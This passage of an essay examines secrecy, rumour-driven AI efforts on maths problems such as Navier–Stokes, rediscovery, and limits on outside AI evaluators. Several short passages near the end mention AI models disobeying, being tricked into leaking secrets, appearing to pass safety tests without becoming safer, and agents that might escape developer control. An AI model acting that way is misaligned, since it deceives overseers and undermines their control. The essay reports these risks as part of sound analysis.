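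| 7 September | Publish, just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes |

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens of text across all the problems, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the work on Navier–Stokes cost $6.5 million and the work on the other problems cost $8.5 million. Not knowing which problems the rumour was about therefore cost OpenAI roughly $8.5 million, although some of that money may have paid for the Euler solution, which turned out to be useful.

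### What the two sides dispute

Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September because the rumour seemed to be about him. He wrote that he and Alpöge would soon publish some work, but did not say what they had proved. Three days later he learned that OpenAI had a blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations.

The word "forced" alarmed him because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen that route, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He did not believe anyone would arrive at it within a few days by giving a model the problem statement. He also says he learned that OpenAI had started with the unforced problem. Throughout the project, he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing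 anyone.

OpenAI replied that its agents had worked on all the variants of the problem. It said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

The two sides also describe the proofs differently. OpenAI wrote that they "differ significantly". At a press briefing, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team, said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Both statements can be true if the proofs share a strategy and differ in the details. When Alpöge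 began to read OpenAI's proof, he thought it looked more like another Euler proof of his and Buckmaster's than the work they had published.

Much of the public argument was about credit, especially whether Alpöge could be an author of a joint paper while working for OpenAI's main competitor. Bubeck called the allegations against him false, and Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* reports that he apologised for the wording of one remark. The dispute over credit doesn't help establish where the ideas came from.

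### What could explain OpenAI's speed

The rumour, a hint about which approach to take, the pair's data, a stronger model and the amount of computing power could each explain part of OpenAI's success. The published record makes it much easier to isolate the effects of some of these factors than others.

The rumour's role in starting the work is the least doubtful, because OpenAI says it launched the effort after hearing the rumour. But OpenAI also cites its model's improvement as a reason. A company with a new model that was unusually good at mathematics would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, so the rumour may have brought the attempt forward by only weeks.

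Nobody had a proof of Navier–Stokes when the rumour began, so nobody could have leaked one. In this respect OpenAI resembled the Ms. Pac-Man players in Montana, who found a manoeuvre because they wrongly believed that others had mastered it. The rumour also had the answer backwards, but this didn't matter because OpenAI had set agents to look for both a proof and a disproof. Such stories usually leave out failures, but OpenAI's account of the same effort reports no solution to any other Millennium problem. The agents may have had only about two days on those problems before OpenAI reassigned them.

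It is harder to tell whether OpenAI also had a direction signal. By 6 September its researchers believed from the rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, so some version they had heard must have named or implied the problem. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because its agents had solved Euler. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the first of the other agents, they finished on 3 or 4 September, about when Buckmaster's message arrived. Buckmaster is an expert on fluid equations, so his message about the rumour was itself a clue to the subject. OpenAI may have chosen Navier–Stokes because of both the Euler result and this clue, but nothing published shows whether the message influenced anyone.

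The more important question is whether rumours influenced OpenAI's choice of the forced route. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, thought it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's work, but he wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". If so, OpenAI had a valuable hint. But the official problem already showed that half of the accepted answers allowed a force. Quanta Magazine says that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Their approach was already known in the field, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web.

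Buckmaster's point about the few days is also weaker than it sounds. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in a combined 100 years of continuous effort. The true figure is lower, because the number of agents grew during the run, but it is still far more than a person could do in a few days. It would also help to know when OpenAI first assigned options C and D, because if agents were already working on them on 1 September, a later hint can't explain why.

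The unforced Euler result is also evidence against simple copying. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used a force, so their published result would not have shown the agents how to do without one. But this applies only to the Euler step, and the agents may still have drawn on the pair's work when they later used a force for Navier–Stokes.

Training data is the hardest explanation for outsiders to test. Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that OpenAI may train on what people type into personal accounts, including Codex, unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts by default. Buckmaster pointed out that OpenAI began to train the new model after he and Alpöge had found their result. The model could therefore have learned from their drafts, but the start date of training doesn't show how recent the data is. OpenAI's statement that nobody accessed specific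 user data doesn't rule out training on the drafts, since a model can absorb a document in training without anyone looking it up. Only OpenAI could check whether the drafts were in its training data.

The Euler result is the best evidence that the new model was unusually strong. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, which is about 5,000 hours in total, or seven months for a single agent. That isn't an enormous amount for such a difficult problem. The effects of the model's strength and the computing power can't be separated using the Navier–Stokes result, because OpenAI increased both during the run. OpenAI could learn more by giving GPT-6 Astra the same prompts and number of agents.

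Others may not have been far behind. Tao thought that nothing in principle stopped the pair's method from reaching Navier–Stokes. According to eChai Ventures, Alex Gerko, a financier who funds a prize for AI mathematics, argued that somebody with home computers and modest funds could have got there within a few months. If he was right, OpenAI's spending gained it only months. Within hours of the pair's announcement, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two co-authors also announced a blowup for the unforced Euler equations, though Tao noted that they still had to prove part of it rigorously. Because the problem was so crowded, a matching result within months would be weak evidence of a leak.

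### Unit distances

OpenAI's own secrets have prompted similar efforts elsewhere. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could never grow much faster than n, meaning that if it were written as a power of n, the exponent would approach 1 as n increased. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, explains that OpenAI found larger and larger sets of points for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Many people had written papers on the problem but had made little progress.

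Within days, Anthropic employees said that their own model, Claude Mythos, could solve it too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic gave the problem to separate copies of the model, had one copy summarise the approaches they found, and passed the summary to further copies that worked independently. Mythos found OpenAI's solution but often took a different route. One Anthropic engineer called the alternative proof "cute" and "simple", while the mathematician Daniel Litt thought the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's.

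This looks like inference, because Anthropic chose the problem after learning that an AI model had solved it. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so a model that could find the proof probably existed before OpenAI's announcement. The news may have given Anthropic little more than a reason to try. OpenAI had also published its proof by then, but the two proofs took different routes, which suggests that Mythos wasn't just repeating OpenAI's.

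Anthropic learned from the news that the problem could be solved and that the conjecture was false. Before May, a team would have had to divide its effort between proving the conjecture and looking for a counterexample. If Anthropic didn't tell Mythos to look for a counterexample, the news helped only Anthropic's staff, and the model solved the problem without a hint. Anthropic could have measured the value of the hint by telling only half of the copies of Mythos that the conjecture was false.

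### The same proof three hours apart

Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to protect encrypted messages against copying. Anyone who intercepts an ordinary encrypted message can copy it, and if the key comes out later, everyone with a copy can read it. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so in principle two people can't share a message hidden in one and both read it later. Earlier schemes offered weaker security or were impractically slow.

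On 23 July 2026, two teams posted solutions for one-bit messages, the smallest possible. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* says that Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted theirs at 10:35 a.m. California time, and Seyoon Ragavan of MIT followed three hours and 18 minutes later. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan (2026) reports that the model found the proof in a long conversation with him. The proof shows that if two people could each decrypt the message unusually often, they would have to disagree unusually often.

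The teams did not know about each other. Ananth's student Yao-Ting Lin discovered the overlap. Ragavan had emailed him a proof that morning, but Lin had not been able to open it because he was in a meeting where Ananth was describing a proof of the same result. According to Scientific American, neither paper was public when Lin put the researchers in touch. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) combines their work.

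This is a clear case of independent rediscovery, because neither team knew of the other's result. But both had started from the same talk, which raised the open problem at an event of the Simons Institute, a research centre at Berkeley, and both had asked the same model for help. Ragavan said the idea was only two weeks and a day old. If each team had been equally likely to finish on any of those 15 days, the chance of both finishing on the same day was one in 15. The three-hour gap was therefore lucky, but a gap of a week or so would not have been surprising.

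Scientists usually trust a result more when two teams reach it separately, but *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* argues that two teams relying on the same model may repeat the same mistake. Counting five funded teams as five judgments has the same problem when four of them followed the first. As with software flaws, people who rely on the same few models should also make the same discoveries more often than the historical rates suggest.

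### Two results on 3-SAT

3-SAT is the puzzle of deciding whether each of many statements can be marked "true" or "false" so that a list of conditions, each involving three of the statements, is satisfied. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of statements. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this assumption was wrong. Anthropic also had a faster algorithm and says an internal model found the core of it on 16 October.

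If that date is right, Anthropic didn't get the idea from OpenAI's release, and independent rediscovery is the most likely explanation. The evidence is weaker than in the encryption case because the date comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it hadn't followed a competitor. OpenAI must also have had its result for some time before publishing it, and a rumour could have reached Anthropic in that time, as one had reached OpenAI in September. As with GPT-3, the publication dates alone would be misleading.

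### Tao's warning

On 8 September, the day OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao wrote that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He warned that mathematicians may now have a reason to stop "sharing any promising research directions with the broader community" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought this would reverse centuries of open science and do serious long-term damage to mathematics.

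Tao was concerned about the loss of mathematical ideas as well as who gets the credit. He had compared good open problems to an exhaustible resource, because much of their value lies in the ideas mathematicians develop while trying to solve them. If a company solves a problem with a vast private search, it removes the reason to develop those ideas and may add few of its own. The Navier–Stokes case fits this only in part, since OpenAI published its proof and others can learn from it. But Buckmaster and Alpöge lost the weeks they had wanted for writing a readable account of their own work.

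Tao also gave an example in which the trigger was a published paper. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 246 of each other. On 31 August Stadlmann released a paper that reduced the figure to 240, and by his account AI companies were racing to announce their own improvements on 3 and 4 September. Because the companies could build on her method, this shows how fast they can use a paper, not how much they can infer from a rumour. A mathematician deciding whether to share half-finished work faces much the same risk in either case.

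Willison compared the Navier–Stokes effort to the rumoured software flaws that AI agents can find from a rough description. The comparison holds for the speed of the response, but someone who hears about a flaw knows which program to search. The rumour that reached OpenAI identified the right problem only by accident, if at all, and OpenAI made up for this by trying everything. A vague rumour is therefore most useful to the few companies with enough computing power to do the same, because a mathematician with an ordinary budget still needs to know where to look.

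Nobody appears to have measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive since September. The immediate effect on Buckmaster and Alpöge was the opposite, because they published sooner than they had planned. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and called one of them "AI slop". This fits Hill and Stein's research on structural biologists, who finished their most competitive projects sooner but did them less well. A mathematician who fears a rival may well publish finished work earlier and say less about unfinished work, so the number of new papers could rise even if mathematicians became more secretive.

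If Tao is right, mathematicians would lose the clear benefits of sharing. The talk on unclonable encryption led to two solutions in about two weeks. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems on a public website and works out what the unclear ones mean (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, the site changed 111 of them from open to solved, although some had been solved years earlier. Such a list helps mathematicians find problems worth their time, and it also gives AI companies a ready-made set of targets.

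Researchers also have to decide what to tell AI tools. Axios described the central question of the Navier–Stokes dispute as whether researchers can safely use a frontier lab's products for unpublished discoveries. Those who worry about this can opt out of training or run a model on their own computer, and remain as open with colleagues as before. A study of whether researchers are also sharing less with each other would have to compare talks, lists of open problems and papers that report partial progress in subjects that AI companies have targeted with those in subjects they have left alone.

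## How programmes try to hide their direction, and what it costs

Rivals usually know about a programme with hundreds of staff, a large budget and its own buildings long before it has any results. Unlike a mathematician worried about rivals, it cannot stay hidden by keeping quiet about unfinished work. It can still try to hide its purpose, its approach and its working methods, but the measures that protect these secrets also hinder the team's own research.

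### Cover names and censors

The Manhattan Project tried to hide its existence. Los Alamos received its post through a numbered box in Santa Fe, and wartime censorship rules discouraged the press from writing about atomic energy. The rules failed twice in March 1944, when *Astounding* published Cartmill's story about an atomic bomb and a Cleveland newspaper described a closed city in New Mexico. Censorship worked better after the censors noticed a problem, and stories of atomic war disappeared from *Astounding* for a year.

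Press controls could not stop spies, and the Soviet leadership apparently knew of the American work by the autumn of 1941. But the captured German scientists had not thought a bomb was practical until they heard about Hiroshima. Censorship may have helped to keep them ignorant, though people who think a weapon is impractical may not look hard for signs that others are building one.

Code names are still in use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, often tests models that their developers haven't announced. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the nonprofit gives each of these models an animal name, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it means, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab".

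A code name is little use if staff answer questions carelessly. METR warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to something. Suppose a journalist asks about each of six companies that might have given METR a new model. An employee who truthfully denies five and declines to comment on the sixth has revealed which company it was. The only safe answer is one that staff give in every case, so METR provides standard responses and makes new employees practise them in mock interviews.

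METR also warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, poorly soundproofed rooms, and forecasts on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. A well-informed bet can move a market's odds, much as informed buyers may have moved the price of the lithium shares that Alchian studied. Staff must also avoid remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close" to some ability, because listeners may assume METR has seen the unreleased models. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses but doesn't say how many it contains, so outsiders can't judge how well the rules work.

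### Vague goals and decoys

The easiest way to hide a direction is to describe the goal so broadly that it could fit any method. Safe Superintelligence is named after what it wants to build, which doesn't reveal how it plans to build it. The company had no product when it raised $1 billion in 2024, so rivals had no outputs to copy or performance to study.

Few companies can do this. In Bhattacharya and Ritter's model, firms reveal useful information because they have to convince investors. Sutskever's reputation may have convinced his investors instead. A less famous founder would probably have had to demonstrate something.

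A team can also pursue several approaches at once, so that rivals don't know which to copy. The Manhattan Project worked on uranium-235 and plutonium in parallel, so a spy who saw only the spending might not have known which to copy until the Smyth report disclosed that both had worked.

Extra projects that serve only as decoys are expensive. In the earlier example with 20 possible approaches, a rival who knows the right one needs a single try. If the first team adds three convincing decoys, the rival has four approaches to choose from and needs 2.5 tries on average. The team has funded three extra projects, and its rival needs only 1.5 more tries on average. Decoys make more sense if they are cheap to fake, if several rivals are watching, or if the team isn't sure which approach will work and would have tried the others anyway.

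A programme can also withhold nearly all its results, so that nobody can do what Flerov did and draw a conclusion from silence on one subject. But this hides far more results. In the earlier example, the selective company withheld results on 90 per cent of the approaches that worked and 10 per cent of those that didn't, while the more secretive one withheld 90 per cent and 80 per cent. If each explores 100 approaches and 10 of them work, the selective company withholds 18 results and the more secretive one withholds 81.

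All 63 extra results are failures. Publishing them would save other researchers from repeating them, but it would help rivals in the same way.

### MIRI's silence by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make future AI systems safe, adopted a policy much like this in November 2018. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how openly researchers should share potentially dangerous work.

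MIRI worried that a better theory of how to control AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which ideas would do so. It compared safety ideas to two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible rounding error in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the computer. MIRI would want to spread a safety idea like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. If a safety idea was more like probability theory, its dangerous uses might take years to appear, so MIRI favoured long delays before releasing anything.

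MIRI also believed that secrecy would speed up its research. Its researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas they might later regret publishing, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The only evidence for this was their own impressions. Secrecy would also let them spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders.

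MIRI expected to pay for these benefits in several ways:

- **Recruitment:** It would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with possible new researchers.
- **Feedback:** Visitors and scientists elsewhere couldn't comment on work they hadn't seen.
- **Money:** Donors would find it harder to tell whether the research was worth supporting.
- **Administration:** Keeping secrets takes effort and strains relationships.

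It also acknowledged that the longer it waited to release a result, the more likely somebody else was to waste effort finding it independently.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the unpublished research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The team had been trying to find new foundations for safe AI that did not rely on the usual methods of machine learning. Soares didn't know whether the cause was the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory.

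Soares assessed the research but not its secrecy. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or they might have had little to offer on a problem that few of them were studying. Without seeing the work, they couldn't tell afterwards which was true.

MIRI's fundraising went better than the drawbacks listed in its policy might suggest. In 2020 it received at least $6.3 million from donors and spent slightly more than $7.4 million. It skipped its usual winter fundraiser, partly because support had been so strong. Most of the money came from one large funder, Open Philanthropy, which could ask for a private explanation more easily than hundreds of small donors.

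MIRI went on publishing about other subjects, and warned that this public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Its 2020 papers included work on Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis you have considered. Neither revealed the main project, which the 2018 announcement had described only in general terms, for example as a search for new foundations for optimization.

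The secrecy policy seems to have protected MIRI's direction, but this was an easy test, since rivals have little reason to copy research that doesn't work. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top priority, and that work consists largely of talking to outsiders.

### Compartments and late papers

Compartments protect a method by limiting how many people know it. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can read its answers. They also work on a private copy of METR's testing software, so colleagues can't see their changes. If an intruder gets into one project, the others should stay safe.

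Compartments may keep a solution from the people who need it, as with Wiener's integral equation, or delay a problem for years before it reaches someone who can solve it, as with Ellis's idea at GCHQ. They also don't stop an authorised member from leaking secrets, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

A company can instead publish its method late. Google DeepMind reportedly placed a six-month embargo on some of its papers. How much such a delay helps depends on what else the company releases in the meantime. DeepSeek and Baker's group both had working systems within six months, without a full paper to follow. So if rivals can already study a product that uses the new method, a six-month delay may cover most of the period in which the paper would have helped them. After that, the company loses little by publishing, and its researchers get their credit.

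If there is no product, the paper may be the first public sign of the result, and the embargo then adds a full six months to the company's lead. Outsiders can't tell how much the delays at Google DeepMind have slowed anyone, because they don't know when each paper was ready or who would have used it.

Computer security specialists have long distrusted security that depends on hiding a method. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should be safe even if the enemy steals the design. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and keeps away outsiders who might have found the flaws.

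AI companies can follow Kerckhoffs only up to a point. The users of a cipher can publish its design because they rely on a separate key, which they can replace if somebody steals it. An AI company's valuable secret is the training method, and once a rival learns it, the company can't take that knowledge back. But it can still assume that the secret will get out and avoid any plan that needs a long lead over rivals.

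### Projects with mostly AI workers

Many secrets leak through people who change jobs or talk to friends. A project that used AI systems for most of its research would have fewer such people. AI workers can't resign, and a company can control them in ways that human workers would mostly refuse, by recording everything they write, erasing their memories and giving each copy only the information it needs for one task.

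The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting it out in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 18 per cent with 20 people and 95 per cent with 300.

This calculation assumes that the AI workers never leak anything, which may be too optimistic. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a trick that gets one copy to reveal a secret would probably work on thousands. The models may also disobey. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a recent wave of AI misbehaviour. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety tests. The few remaining people would also know more than most employees do now, so each could do more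 damage by leaking.

Even a tiny team can give away its existence. Buckmaster and Alpöge were only two people working with AI models, but a garbled rumour, apparently about them, prompted a rival to start work.

AI workers would also need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. A company would have to pay for these without showing investors its best work, but it could sell weaker models to the public or take money from a government. It might need to release strong models to learn from how customers use them. Dismissing most of its researchers would attract attention, though it could move them to other projects instead or claim to be cutting costs.

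These objections show that a large project is hard to hide. Its achievements are easier to hide, because satellite images can't show what the computers in a data centre are doing. If progress became very fast, a company might need to keep its progress secret for only a few months to gain a decisive lead.

Better secrecy would keep information from governments and the public as well as from competitors. Outsiders might not believe an employee who tried to raise the alarm, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. They would probably want to see internal documents or records of what the systems had done, which a secretive company would guard most closely.

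### Warning defenders without telling rivals

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 warned software makers and informed competitors at the same time.

Computer security already uses embargoes to warn one group before another. They are part of what Hall and colleagues call coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which they contrast with full disclosure, where everyone, including attackers, learns the details at once. The PHP embargo held for about two months, even though it eventually involved close to 100 organisations.

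Confidential warnings work better for a single flaw than for a general ability. The PHP developers knew which code to repair and which organisations distributed it. A model that can find flaws in almost any important program concerns nearly every software maker, and Anthropic couldn't have written to them all without the news getting out. If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak among 500 recipients would be about 99 per cent. Ding's favourable result for confidential reports rests on the assumption that they never leak, which is more realistic when there are few recipients.

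A company can still choose how much to put in a public warning. Software makers need to know what kinds of flaw a model can find and how soon attackers may have a similar one. They have less use for the model's scores in mathematics or general reasoning, which mainly interest customers, investors and competitors. But the company may need to include some performance figures to convince busy people that the danger is real.

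### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies can also show their secrets to independent evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. In October, Anthropic therefore began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

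According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to a competitor. Possible safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping an evaluator from working inside two companies at the same time.

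*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but new ones need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said it usually removes confidential details but doesn't seek a veto over entire reports, and that evaluators can mention any large cuts. One of Reuters' sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, so the dispute may have changed quickly.

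METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first results under the new arrangement, appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. The conclusions did depend on removed material, because Anthropic had cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the cuts hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

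The cuts matter because, according to METR, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what to make of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An outside scientist trying to form an independent view would have lacked much of the evidence.

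Secrecy had caused less trouble in an earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report found that, except where it said so, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might escape their developers' control, which is a less sensitive subject than the speed of AI research. A reliable figure for how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers would be a feasibility signal for every competitor, and an account of how they achieved it would also be a direction signal. A government would want the same facts to judge how soon much more powerful systems might arrive. One of Reuters' sources said more generally that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's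 risk.

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies face legal and social barriers to sharing detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public reports, which seldom describe those practices in enough detail to copy. More openness would also let outside scientists help set safety standards. These scientists have less to gain from speed than company employees do, so they would probably balance speed and safety differently. Readers who can see the evidence can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

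Cotra accepts that companies will have to make some cuts to protect intellectual property. Her first argument also shows why companies will resist, since a description detailed enough for a competitor to copy a safety method may reveal a lot about how the company trains its models. Companies could publish the parts about monitoring and withhold those about training, but some details will concern both.

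The best argument for confidential access is that evaluators may see evidence that a company would never publish. If a company had to either publish everything or show nobody, it would often show nobody. But voluntary access lasts only as long as the company allows it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, might not receive the two companies' latest ones. For Anthropic, it was the second such refusal within a month.

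METR's statements about redactions are a partial remedy. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least lets readers judge how much of the argument they have to take on trust. The table may also help competitors by giving them a rough idea of which information Anthropic thinks would be most useful to them.
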